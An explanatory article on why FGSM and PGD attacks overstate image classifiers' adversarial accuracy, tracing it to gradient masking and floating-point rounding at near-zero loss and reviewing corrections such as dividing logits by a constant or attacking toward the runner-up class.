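# How first-order attacks overstate adversarial accuracy, and how to correct the figure

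## What adversarial accuracy measures, and why it is an upper bound

Adversarial accuracy is the share of test images that an image classifier still labels correctly after an attack has altered them by a small, limited amount. It is the standard measure of a classifier's robustness, meaning its resistance to deliberate tampering with its inputs. The alterations are usually too slight for a person to notice, but they can make an ordinary neural network mislabel every image. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes a network that labels 94.78 percent of clean test images correctly and none of them under attack.

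Adversarial accuracy depends on the attack as much as on the classifier. Most common attacks follow the gradient of the network's loss. When that gradient is misleading, they miss alterations that would have caused a misclassification, and the classifier seems more robust than it is. In a preprint of June 2020, Lee and Chandrakasan argued that this happens even in networks not designed to resist attack. They traced the error to three causes and proposed a correction to the attack for each. The preprint seems to have no later published version.

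### Classifiers, losses and adversarial examples

A classifier takes an image $x$, which is a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and computes one number for each class. These numbers $z_1, \dots, z_C$ are the logits, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. The gap between the largest and the second largest logit is the logit margin. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

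$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The cross-entropy loss, which training pushes down, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class $t$:

$$\ell(f(x), t) = -\log p_t = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq t} e^{\,z_i - z_t}\Big)$$

The second form shows that the loss grows when wrong classes have larger logits than the correct one. It shrinks towards zero as the correct logit rises further above the others, though in exact arithmetic it never reaches zero.

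An adversarial example is an altered image $x + \delta$ that the network misclassifies even though the perturbation $\delta$ stays within a fixed budget $\varepsilon$. Most papers measure the size of $\delta$ with one of two norms. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the $L_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. The $\varepsilon$-ball of $x$ is the set of all images within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), a public leaderboard of robust models, sets the budget at 8/255 in $L_\infty$ and 0.5 in $L_2$.

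These two budgets allow different perturbations. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a perturbation that changes each one by 8/255 has an $L_2$ norm of about 1.74. An $L_2$ budget of 0.5, spread evenly, changes each value by only about 2.3/255, but it also permits a large change concentrated on a few pixels. Both customary budgets are small enough that the correct label should stay the same. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that resistance to such small perturbations is necessary for robustness in the wider sense but far from sufficient.

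### FGSM, R-FGSM and PGD

An attacker who knows the network's weights can look for an adversarial example by raising the loss. Near $x$ the loss is roughly linear:

$$\ell(f(x+\delta), t) \approx \ell(f(x), t) + g^\top \delta, \qquad g = \nabla_x\, \ell(f(x), t)$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. One pass of back-propagation through the network yields it, and back-propagations are the usual unit for counting what an attack costs. Within an $L_\infty$ budget, the perturbation that increases the linear approximation most moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign. That is the Fast Gradient Sign Method, or FGSM:

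$$x_{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g)$$

For an $L_2$ budget the best direction is the gradient itself, scaled to length $\varepsilon$, so $g / \|g\|_2$ takes the place of $\mathrm{sign}(g)$.

FGSM relies on a gradient computed at a single point, and the loss may bend sharply just there. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, therefore put a small random step in front of it. Lee and Chandrakasan call this version R-FGSM and split the budget evenly between the random step and the gradient step:

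$$x' = x + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\mathrm{sign}(r), \qquad x_{adv} = x' + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'}\, \ell(f(x'), t)\big)$$

where $r$ is a vector of normally distributed random numbers. The attack still costs one back-propagation.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{(s+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^{(s)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^{(s)}}\, \ell(f(x^{(s)}), t)\big)\Big)$$

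The operator $\Pi_\varepsilon$ projects the result back into the $\varepsilon$-ball around the original image. In $L_\infty$ this means clipping each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. In $L_2$ it means scaling the perturbation down to length $\varepsilon$ if it is longer. PGD normally starts from a random point in the ball. An evaluator can run it several times from different starts and count an image as broken if any run succeeds.

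The PGD formula in the appendix of the 2020 preprint clips each step, whereas the standard form clips the accumulated perturbation. Under the preprint's formula, a step no larger than $\varepsilon$ would pass through the clip unchanged, and the perturbation could leave the ball as the steps add up. This is almost certainly a typesetting error, since the accompanying text describes the clip as keeping the perturbation inside the ball. The projected form above is the one to use.

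PGD owes much of its standing to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, so the paper conjectured that no attack limited to first-order information (gradients) would find much better maxima. It added that the experiments could not rule out isolated maxima with far higher loss. Yet *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) still describes accuracy under a fixed PGD attack, reported next to clean accuracy, as the typical way to measure robustness.

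### What a failed attack leaves open

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Adversarial accuracy replaces "every perturbation" with the single perturbation $\delta_i^{att}$ that a particular attack returns for image $i$. For $N$ test images with correct labels $t_i$, and with $c(\cdot)$ for the predicted class:

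$$\text{robust} = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,i : c(x_i + \delta) = t_i \text{ for all } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

$$\text{adversarial} = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,i : c(x_i + \delta_i^{att}) = t_i \,\}$$

Any image that counts toward robust accuracy also counts toward adversarial accuracy, because the attack's perturbation is one of those in the ball. Robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed adversarial accuracy.

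Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90 of 100 unperturbed test images, and PGD finds adversarial examples for 40 of those 90. The other 50 survive, so adversarial accuracy is 50 percent. Anyone can verify the 40 successes by running the classifier on the altered images and checking that each label is wrong and no pixel has changed by more than $\varepsilon$. But the attack's output doesn't show which of the 50 survivors have an adversarial example that PGD missed. If 15 of them do, and the other 35 have none anywhere in their ball, robust accuracy is 35 percent and the overestimation is 15 percentage points.

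An attack cannot push adversarial accuracy below robust accuracy, because it would have to produce an adversarial example for an image that has none. A second attack on the 50 survivors can therefore only lower the count or leave it unchanged. Testing more images does not help, since the same attack would miss roughly the same proportion of 10,000 images. Only an adversarial accuracy of zero establishes robust accuracy without further evidence, because robust accuracy cannot be lower than zero. The network that Salvatore and colleagues describe has an adversarial accuracy of zero at a budget of 8/255 in $L_\infty$. For a network like that, any positive figure from a weaker attack is entirely overestimation.

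Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that breaking a defence takes one working attack, whereas defending it means showing that no attack works. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which deals with attacks on text, starts from the same point and recommends that evaluators report failed attacks together with the search procedure used, because failure depends partly on the search.

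Computing robust accuracy exactly for budgets of this kind is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, according to Croce and colleagues, and exact methods do not scale to large models. Verification methods can prove a lower bound, though often a loose one. Attacks give an upper bound, and how tight it is depends on details such as the step size and the number of iterations. Croce and colleagues report that AutoAttack, their standard sequence of four attacks, gave one published model a robust accuracy of 18.50 percent. One of the four is a random search that uses no gradients, and restarting it 30 times instead of once lowered the figure to 7.40 percent.

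Part of the gap comes from the attack's objective. The attacker wants a wrong label, but PGD maximises the cross-entropy loss as a proxy. This loss can rise when several wrong classes each gain a little, even if none overtakes the correct one. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that this mismatch makes common attacks overestimate robustness.

Terminology differs between papers, which can mislead anyone comparing them. Durgule and many others call accuracy under PGD "robust accuracy". *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) uses "adversarial accuracy" for the true share, the reverse of the usage here.

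### Gradient masking

Gradient masking is any condition in which adversarial examples exist but following the gradients does not lead an attack to them. Researchers first studied it in defences that caused it, beginning with defensive distillation. This training scheme stopped attacks based on the network's own gradients, but perturbations made on a different network defeated it.

Tramèr and colleagues tested an Inception v3 network, a large image classifier, that other researchers had hardened by training it on the output of a single-step attack. The attack was a variant of FGSM that steps towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. On 10,000 ImageNet test images, with a perturbation budget of 16/256, the hardened network's accuracy was 73.4 percent under this attack, compared with 78 percent on clean images. Adding the random first step, while keeping the same budget and still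 using one back-propagation, reduced accuracy to 35.2 percent. More than half of the apparent robustness had come from sharp curvature in the loss right next to the test images, which distorted the gradient at the point where the original attack computed it. Perturbations computed on an undefended network also lowered the hardened network's accuracy more than perturbations computed from its own gradient.

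Athalye and colleagues then showed how common the problem was. Of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, all claiming robustness against attackers with full knowledge of the network, they found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for masking that a defence produces by design. Some of these defences contained operations with no usable derivative, some added randomness at test time, and some ran such long chains of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. With attacks adapted to each defence, they broke six of the seven completely and one partially, reducing the accuracy of four to zero. Adversarial training with PGD, which Mądry and colleagues had proposed, kept an accuracy of 47 percent on CIFAR-10, and Athalye and colleagues found no sign of masking in it.

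The same paper lists symptoms that should make an evaluator suspicious:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterated one.
- A black-box attack, which has no access to the network's gradients, succeeds more often than a white-box attack, which does.
- Random sampling inside the $\varepsilon$-ball turns up adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none.
- A much larger budget barely raises the success rate, or an unlimited budget fails to bring accuracy down to zero.

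Athalye and colleagues warn that the list may not catch every case. It also helps only people who think to run the checks, and in 2018 the people with a reason to run them were those evaluating defences.

### The claim about ordinary networks

Lee and Chandrakasan suggest that masking also occurs in conventionally trained networks with no defence. If they are right, it is a problem for anyone who uses FGSM or PGD to compare architectures, widths or regularisation methods, since a difference in adversarial accuracy may reflect how badly the attack fails on each network. They name three causes.

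Near-zero loss arises when a network fits an image so closely that its cross-entropy loss is tiny and limited numerical precision makes the gradient inaccurate. Switching occurs in ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, and in max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in a small window. A perturbation can turn a ReLU on or off or change which value in a window is largest, so the gradient describes a different set of active units from those that process the altered image. Finally, some training conditions, such as an excessive penalty on large weights, produce networks on which PGD needs more iterations than evaluators commonly run. For each cause, Lee and Chandrakasan propose a compensation method that changes the attack but not the model.

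The experiments use CIFAR-10, SVHN (street-view house numbers) and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels. Much of the detailed analysis uses a small network called Simple, which has four convolutional layers, two max-pooling layers and two fully connected layers. A width factor, varied up to 16, multiplies the number of units in every layer except the output. Simple-BN adds batch normalisation, a rescaling of intermediate values, after each convolution. The larger models are WideResNets, deep networks with shortcut connections and wide layers, and for TinyImageNet also VGG-11, an older convolutional design. Most networks trained for 100 epochs with standard optimisers. The budgets are mainly 4/255 and 8/255 in $L_\infty$, and 0.5 and 1.0 in $L_2$.

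A PGD run in the study normally gets nine back-propagations, enough for at most nine iterations. That is short compared with the 20 steps and three restarts Durgule uses, or the 100 to 10,000 iterations Athalye and colleagues ran, as many as the attack needed to converge. Some of the overestimation that Lee and Chandrakasan measured with PGD may therefore come from this small budget, and a longer run of plain PGD could have removed part of it without any correction. This objection does not apply to FGSM, which takes only one gradient step.

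## Why the gradient fails when the loss is close to zero

FGSM uses only one gradient, so no later step can correct an error in it. Errors are a risk on the images that a network classifies most confidently, because their loss is close to zero and their gradient is tiny. A tiny gradient would do no harm in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and rounding can remove part or all of it.

### The gradient of the cross-entropy loss

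Differentiating the loss with respect to each logit gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_t} = p_t - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i} = p_i \quad (i \neq t)$$

Since the probabilities add up to one, $1 - p_t$ equals the sum of the wrong-class probabilities, and the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the pixels:

$$g = \sum_{i \neq t} p_i \, \nabla_x (z_i - z_t)$$

Let $m$ be the logit margin of a correctly classified image. Every wrong logit lies at least $m$ below the correct one, so

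$$p_i \le e^{-(z_t - z_i)} \le e^{-m}$$

Every term in the gradient therefore shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-m}$ as the margin $m$ grows, and the term for the second most likely class shrinks at almost exactly that rate. The loss shrinks at about the same rate, so adding 10 to the margin divides both the loss and the gradient by about 22,000.

Separating the size of the gradient from its direction shows why this should not matter:

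$$g = (1 - p_t) \sum_{i \neq t} q_i \, \nabla_x (z_i - z_t), \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j \neq t} e^{z_j}}$$

The weights $q_i$ add up to one and do not involve the correct logit. The gradient $g$ is small because the factor $1 - p_t$, a single positive number, is small. FGSM uses only the sign of each component of $g$, which a positive factor does not change. The $L_2$ version divides $g$ by its length, which cancels the factor. In exact arithmetic, a gradient of length $10^{-30}$ would produce the same perturbation as a gradient of length 1 in the same direction.

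### Larger weights, same predictions

The margin can be large even when an image is close to the decision boundary, where the network's prediction changes. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, point out that large weights alone can inflate the margin. Multiplying the weights and biases of the last layer by a constant $c > 1$ multiplies every logit by $c$. The order of the logits stays the same, so the network gives the same prediction for every image, perturbed or not, and its robust accuracy doesn't change. But the margin grows from $m$ to $cm$, and $1 - p_t$ falls from roughly $e^{-m}$ to roughly $e^{-cm}$.

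Small changes in several layers have the same effect. Ignoring biases, increasing the weights in each of the Simple network's six weighted layers by a little over 17 percent multiplies the logits by about 2.6. A margin of 7.2 would then grow to about 18.7, making $1 - p_t$ about 100,000 times smaller.

Once a network classifies every training image correctly, ordinary training still pushes its weights to grow, because scaling up the logits lowers the loss further and the loss never quite reaches zero. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, works against this growth.

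With more than two classes, the scaling also shifts the weights $q_i$ towards the most likely wrong class. This changes the perturbation somewhat, but it still points towards that class.

### A worked example in single precision

Lee and Chandrakasan measured margins on a Simple network with a width factor of 4, trained on CIFAR-10 without explicit regularisation. They attacked it with FGSM at a budget of 8/255 in $L_\infty$. The mean margin was 7.20 on images where the attack succeeded and 18.73 where it failed.

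The table shows the results of applying single precision, the usual 32-bit number format, to those two means. These results are calculated rather than measured in the study, and the calculation ignores every wrong class except the runner-up. The closest numbers to 1 that the format can store are 0.99999994 and 1.00000012, and the computer rounds any value between either of these and 1 to the nearer of the two.

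| Quantity | Margin 7.20 | Margin 18.73 |
|---|---|---|
| $e^{-m}$ | 7.47 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.34 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Exact probability of the correct class | 0.999254 | 0.9999999927 |
| Stored probability of the correct class | 0.999254 | 1 |
| Computed gradient for the correct logit | −7.46 × 10⁻⁴ | 0 |
| Computed gradient for the runner-up's logit | 7.46 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.34 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Computed loss | 7.46 × 10⁻⁴ | 0 |

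At a margin of 7.20, rounding changes the gradient by about one part in ten thousand at most. At a margin of 18.73, the correct class's term drops out of the gradient because its probability is so close to 1 that single precision rounds it to 1. The runner-up's term survives because single precision can represent numbers far smaller than $10^{-9}$.

The attack then follows $\nabla_x z_i$ for the runner-up instead of $\nabla_x (z_i - z_t)$, and the two can point in opposite directions. For example, brightening a pixel might raise the runner-up's logit at a rate of 2 and the correct logit at a rate of 5. This widens the margin, so the attack should darken the pixel. Without the correct-class term, FGSM uses only the positive rate of 2 and brightens it.

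In this two-class simplification, the term disappears once $e^{-m}$ falls to $2^{-24}$, at a margin of 16.64. At a margin of 14, the term can already be wrong by several percent. Other wrong classes would hardly change the threshold unless most of them nearly tied with the runner-up.

The result also depends on how the software computes the gradient. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025), which investigates vanishing gradients in the widely used PyTorch library, gives the gradient as the softmax output minus the label vector. For the correct class that is $p_t - 1$, as in the table. PyTorch's built-in cross-entropy function works with the logarithm of the softmax, but the term is still 0 because $\log p_t$ rounds to 0 and its exponential is 1. Software that added up the wrong-class probabilities to obtain $1 - p_t$ would keep the term.

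### Underflow at larger margins

A still larger margin also removes the runner-up's term, through underflow. $e^{-m}$ becomes smaller than any positive number in the format, so the computer stores zero. The threshold is the margin at which $e^{-m}$ equals the smallest positive number in the format. Yu and Xu, in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (CVPR 2023), put it at about 16.64 in half precision, 103.28 in single and 744.44 in double.

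The whole gradient is zero beyond the threshold, so FGSM returns the image unchanged. R-FGSM and PGD apply only their random first step, unless that step reaches a point with a usable gradient.

The half-precision threshold equals the margin at which single precision loses the correct-class term, because both correspond to $2^{-24}$, but the two failures are different. In single precision, margins between about 16.64 and 103.28 leave an incomplete gradient, and only larger margins leave no gradient at all. The mean margin in Lee and Chandrakasan's network is 18.73, near the low end of this range, so underflow does not explain a typical failure there.

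Single-precision rounding explains the apparent robustness of one defence that Yu and Xu examined. A CIFAR-10 network from the neural level sets method had margins in the thousands, mostly far beyond the single-precision threshold. PGD with 100 iterations reduced its accuracy only from 81.30 percent on clean images to 79.12 percent, whereas the best attack on record had reduced it to 39.77 percent.

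### Rounding near the decision boundary

Yu and Xu's other examples show that underflow cannot explain every failure. In one, a network defended with hypersphere embedding had margins below 1, yet its accuracy was 61.43 percent under PGD and 53.74 percent under the best attack on record. Yu and Xu attribute such cases to rounding error that grows as an image approaches the decision boundary.

To test this, they rescaled the logits at every step of the attack to hold the margin at a chosen value $T$. In a two-class half-precision example, the relative error in the gradient was smallest near $T = 1$ and rose again as $T$ approached zero. The success of a full attack on a ten-class network depended on $T$ in a similar way. On images where PGD had failed, the correct logit's lead quickly fell almost to zero but stayed positive, whereas with rescaled logits it went on to become negative.

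The measurements show that rescaling helps, but the evidence that rounding is the reason is weaker. In the experiment, $T$ became small because Yu and Xu scaled the logits down, which also shrinks the gradient. When an image approaches the boundary between two classes without any rescaling, $p_t$ approaches one half, so the factor $1 - p_t$ is large and rounding hardly affects it.

In their own precision test, accuracy under PGD was nearly the same in half, single and double precision. A follow-up, *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), bounds the relative error by a fixed rounding error divided by the size of the scaled gradient. The rounding error is $2^{-23}$ in single precision and $2^{-52}$ in double. If such errors were stopping the attack, making them 500 million times smaller should have changed the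 result.

Another explanation, which holds even in exact arithmetic, is based on the weights $q_i$. When the logits differ by less than 1, every wrong class has a substantial weight, so the gradient pushes the image towards all of them at once. Scaling the logits up concentrates the push on the wrong class with the largest logit. Yu and colleagues also find that the best scaling depends on the logits and changes from one step to the next, which is consistent with either explanation.

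### Defensive distillation

Vanishing gradients of this kind caused the masking in defensive distillation. The defence trains a network with its logits divided by a constant $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. It then trains a second network of the same shape on the first one's output probabilities, at the same temperature. The second network classifies new images with the temperature set back to 1.

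During training, the softmax divides the second network's logits by $T$, so the network has to produce logits about $T$ times larger than usual to reach confident probabilities. At test time, the softmax no longer divides them by $T$. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2017), Carlini and Wagner found that at $T = 100$ the absolute values of the logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 in a network without distillation. In 32-bit arithmetic, the wrong-class probabilities usually rounded to zero, and the gradient almost always did.

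This made the defence look strong. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the success rate of an earlier attack fell from 91 percent at $T = 1$ to 24 percent at $T = 5$ and 0.5 percent at $T = 100$. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which works on the logits and avoids the softmax, succeeded on every image at $T = 100$. When they trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100, the size of the perturbation their attack needed was almost unrelated to the temperature (correlation −0.05), because raising the temperature had enlarged the logits without moving the decision boundary further from the images.

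Dividing the logits by $T$ again repaired one older attack, based on the L-BFGS optimisation method, but not FGSM. Carlini and Wagner could not explain why FGSM still failed. A single-step attack therefore needs a usable gradient, but having one may not be enough.

### The same symptom without a defence

Lee and Chandrakasan's Simple network was not designed to resist attack, but it shows similar signs. On images where FGSM failed, the mean loss was 0.0011 and the mean gradient length was 0.0339, compared with 0.0643 and 2.0686 where it succeeded. Many of the failures had a loss below $10^{-8}$. In single precision that almost certainly means exactly zero, because the smallest positive loss the usual formula can return is about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$.

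These averages also show that near-zero loss does not explain every failure. A margin of 18.73 corresponds to a loss of about $7 \times 10^{-9}$, but the mean loss on the failed images was more than 100,000 times that. Some of those images must have had much smaller margins and gradients that rounding barely affected. FGSM may have missed adversarial examples for those images for other reasons, or there may have been none to find.

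A transferred attack provides stronger evidence. Lee and Chandrakasan trained a second network with the same architecture, width and initial weights, but with weight decay, and computed FGSM perturbations on it. At 8/255, these perturbations reduced the original network's accuracy to 13.22 percent, while FGSM with the original network's own gradients reduced it to 14.04 percent. The attacker with less information did better, which is a warning sign of gradient masking.

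The difference is only 82 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, and it comes from one pair of networks. But it understates the problem, because the two attacks may fail on different images. Any image that only the transferred attack breaks has an adversarial example within the budget, even if an image that only the other attack breaks offsets it in the totals.

Lee and Chandrakasan plotted the loss around one such image, which had a loss of exactly zero. Moving along the network's own gradient did not raise the loss even at 16/255, twice the budget. Moving along the other network's gradient raised it easily, as did moving along a gradient computed with the runner-up class as the label instead of the correct class.

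### Weight decay, width and batch normalisation

Attacking with the runner-up as the label gives an estimate of how much near-zero loss inflates adversarial accuracy. Lee and Chandrakasan compared four networks on CIFAR-10: the Simple network above, the same network with weight decay, one with four times as many units per layer, and one with batch normalisation. The table shows how many percentage points of adversarial accuracy each network lost when the attack switched labels. For FGSM and PGD the losses were:

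| Attack and budget | No regularisation | Weight decay | Four times the width | Batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, $L_\infty$, 4/255 | 8.71 | 4.48 | 19.48 | 18.73 |
| FGSM, $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 10.96 | 8.12 | 18.43 | 19.99 |
| PGD, $L_\infty$, 4/255 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 4.51 | 6.16 |
| PGD, $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 2.05 |
| FGSM, $L_2$, 0.5 | 5.08 | 2.41 | 16.54 | 16.78 |
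| FGSM, $L_2$, 1.0 | 11.61 | 7.91 | 27.34 | 21.02 |
| PGD, $L_2$, 0.5 | 2.84 | 0.57 | 15.29 | 12.68 |
| PGD, $L_2$, 1.0 | 3.79 | 2.14 | 19.62 | 9.45 |

Weight decay reduced FGSM's overestimate of accuracy in every row, as expected from the argument about large weights, but the overestimate was still at least 8 points at 8/255. Greater width and batch normalisation increased it in every row, often several times over.

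The small overestimates for PGD at 8/255 can mislead. Plain PGD had already reduced the unregularised network's accuracy to 0.24 percent, so a stronger attack could lower it by at most 0.24 points. Where plain PGD leaves more images correctly classified, as with the wide network under an $L_2$ budget of 1.0, the overestimate reaches almost 20 points, because repeating the gradient step helps little if the gradient remains useless.

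The table records accuracy but not margins, so it does not show why width and batch normalisation have this effect. Wider networks may simply fit the training images more closely. Lee and Chandrakasan leave the question to future theoretical work. Large convolutional weights probably do not explain the result for the network with batch normalisation, because the normalisation after each convolution cancels any constant factor in its weights. The extra margin would have to come from the fully connected layers or from the scaling factors that batch normalisation learns.

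### Zero gradients in ballot-reading networks

Mahmood and colleagues found gradients that were entirely zero in networks trained for a very easy task. The networks classify small images of bubbles on American ballot papers as marked or unmarked. They are research models and do not come from any vote-counting machine. Because most bubbles are plainly empty or plainly filled, the networks can become extremely confident.

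The study ran PGD for 20 steps with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) on 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles that each network classified correctly. It counted a gradient as zero only if every component was exactly zero. A ResNet-20, a small relative of the WideResNets, had a zero gradient at the first step on all 1,000 images when trained only on clear bubbles. A small convolutional network had a zero gradient on all 500 marked bubbles and on none of the blank ones. A linear classifier had no zero gradients.

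After ambiguous marks were added to the training data, the ResNet-20 had zero gradients on fewer bubbles, 23 marked and 156 blank. The small network still had zero gradients on 498 of the 500 marked bubbles, so the change did not reliably solve the problem.

To find the cause, Mahmood and colleagues worked through the last layer by hand for two similar marks. The gradient was zero for the mark with logits of 49.218 and −48.582, a margin of 97.8, but not for the mark with logits of 18.516 and −18.059, a margin of about 36.6.

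The first margin is slightly below Yu and Xu's single-precision threshold of 103.28, so the wrong-class probability, about $3 \times 10^{-43}$, is still representable. However, it is stored as a subnormal number, a form used for values below about $10^{-38}$ that has reduced precision. Some hardware and software replace subnormal numbers with zero, which would lower the threshold to about 87.3. Later multiplications in back-propagation could also reduce the value to zero. Mahmood and colleagues add that PyTorch by default performs convolutions on NVIDIA hardware in a format with a 10-bit mantissa, which makes the logits themselves less accurate.

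At a margin of 36.6, the correct-class term should already be zero, so the gradient is incomplete. The missing term probably matters less with two classes than with ten. In both examples, the two logits are almost exact opposites. If their gradients are also opposites, losing one term halves the gradient without changing its sign.

The effect on measured robustness was large for some networks. Mahmood and colleagues attacked the ResNet-20 trained with ambiguous marks using APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. When the attack used cross-entropy loss, accuracy rose from 16.8 percent at a budget of 4/255 to 64.7 percent at 16/255, and was still 64.4 percent at 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the whole image. When the attack used a loss computed directly from the logits, accuracy was zero at every budget tested.

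Mahmood and colleagues believed they were the first to observe zero gradients in undefended classifiers, but Lee and Chandrakasan had reported near-zero loss in such networks five years earlier. A zero gradient also did not always mean that a better attack could find an adversarial example. On the ResNet-20 trained only on clear bubbles, accuracy stayed at 100 percent under both the cross-entropy and logit-based losses at budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. The results differed clearly only at larger budgets. At 32/255, accuracy was still 100 percent under cross-entropy but 92.1 percent under the logit-based loss.

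## Correcting for near-zero loss

An attack can get a usable gradient from a very confident network by computing a different loss, while keeping the network, image and budget the same. Lee and Chandrakasan tested two such changes: dividing the logits by a constant before the softmax, and replacing the correct label in the loss with another class. Other researchers have designed new losses for the same purpose.

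### Dividing the logits by a constant

With a constant $T > 1$, the attack follows the gradient of $\ell(z/T, t)$ instead of $\ell(z, t)$:

$$\nabla_x\, \ell(z/T, t) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i \neq t} p_i^{(T)}\, \nabla_x (z_i - z_t), \qquad p_i^{(T)} = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ affects FGSM only by changing the probabilities, because the factor $1/T$ is the same for every pixel. On the images where FGSM failed on the Simple network, the mean margin was 18.73. Dividing by $T = 10$ reduces this to 1.87, and in the two-class simplification the runner-up's probability rises from about $7 \times 10^{-9}$ to 0.13. The correct-class term then no longer rounds to zero in single precision.

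A larger $T$ is not always better, because dividing the logits by $T$ also evens out the weights of the wrong classes in the gradient. Suppose the runner-up's logit is 3 above that of the next wrong class. Without division, the runner-up has about 20 times as much weight as that class. With $T = 10$ it has 1.35 times as much, and with $T = 100$ only 1.03 times. As $T$ grows, the gradient approaches the direction that raises the average logit relative to the correct one, regardless of which wrong class is closest to overtaking it.

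The right constant also depends on the network. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran 100 iterations of PGD on the network from the neural level sets defence, dividing its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. With undivided logits, almost every component of the gradient was zero and PGD achieved very little. Rescaling alone made the result much more accurate. This network has margins in the thousands, so dividing by 10, which works well on the Simple network, would leave most of them in the hundreds, still above the single-precision underflow threshold of about 103.

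### Computing the loss towards the runner-up

The second correction keeps the logits as they are and uses the second most likely class $s$ as the label. The attack then lowers the loss, since a lower loss for class $s$ means a higher probability of that wrong answer. It follows the direction

$$-\nabla_x\, \ell(z, s) = p_t\, \nabla_x (z_s - z_t) + \sum_{i \neq s,\, t} p_i\, \nabla_x (z_s - z_i)$$

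For a confidently classified image, $p_t$ is almost 1 and every other probability is almost zero, which leaves

$$-\nabla_x\, \ell(z, s) \approx \nabla_x (z_s - z_t) = -\nabla_x m$$

This vector points in the direction in which the logit margin $m$ shrinks fastest, and its length does not depend on how confident the network is. At a margin of 18.73, single precision still rounds $p_t$ to exactly 1, but the rounding is harmless because the attack uses $p_t$ rather than $1 - p_t$. The loss is also far from zero, at about 18.73.

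This gradient vanishes as $p_s$ approaches 1, but by then the network predicts class $s$ and the attack has succeeded. The attack uses class $s$ only to choose a direction. It remains untargeted because any wrong label counts as a success.

### Results on the Simple network

Lee and Chandrakasan compared the corrections on the same unregularised Simple network. They also tried a randomly chosen class and the least likely class as labels. The table gives the network's accuracy in percent. Its accuracy on clean images was 84.75%.

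| Attack and budget | Plain | $T = 10$ | $T = 100$ | Random class | Least likely | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, $L_\infty$, 4/255 | 19.50 | 13.77 | 15.38 | 14.59 | 17.62 | 10.79 |
| R-FGSM, $L_\infty$, 4/255 | 29.81 | 30.35 | 30.46 | 30.02 | 30.73 | 29.11 |
| PGD, $L_\infty$, 4/255 | 2.55 | 2.06 | 2.26 | 2.03 | 2.67 | 1.68 |
| FGSM, $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 14.04 | 3.51 | 4.51 | 4.20 | 6.52 | 3.08 |
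| R-FGSM, $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 15.03 | 9.58 | 11.50 | 11.12 | 13.78 | 7.23 |
| PGD, $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0 |
| FGSM, $L_2$, 0.5 | 23.18 | 20.45 | 21.54 | 20.77 | 22.67 | 18.10 |
| R-FGSM, $L_2$, 0.5 | 39.64 | 40.09 | 40.26 | 39.81 | 40.33 | 39.08 |
| PGD, $L_2$, 0.5 | 6.67 | 5.06 | 5.75 | 5.25 | 6.85 | 3.83 |
| FGSM, $L_2$, 1.0 | 17.75 | 7.75 | 9.56 | 9.03 | 12.32 | 6.14 |
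| R-FGSM, $L_2$, 1.0 | 19.84 | 17.88 | 19.04 | 18.36 | 20.32 | 15.24 |
| PGD, $L_2$, 1.0 | 3.82 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.03 |

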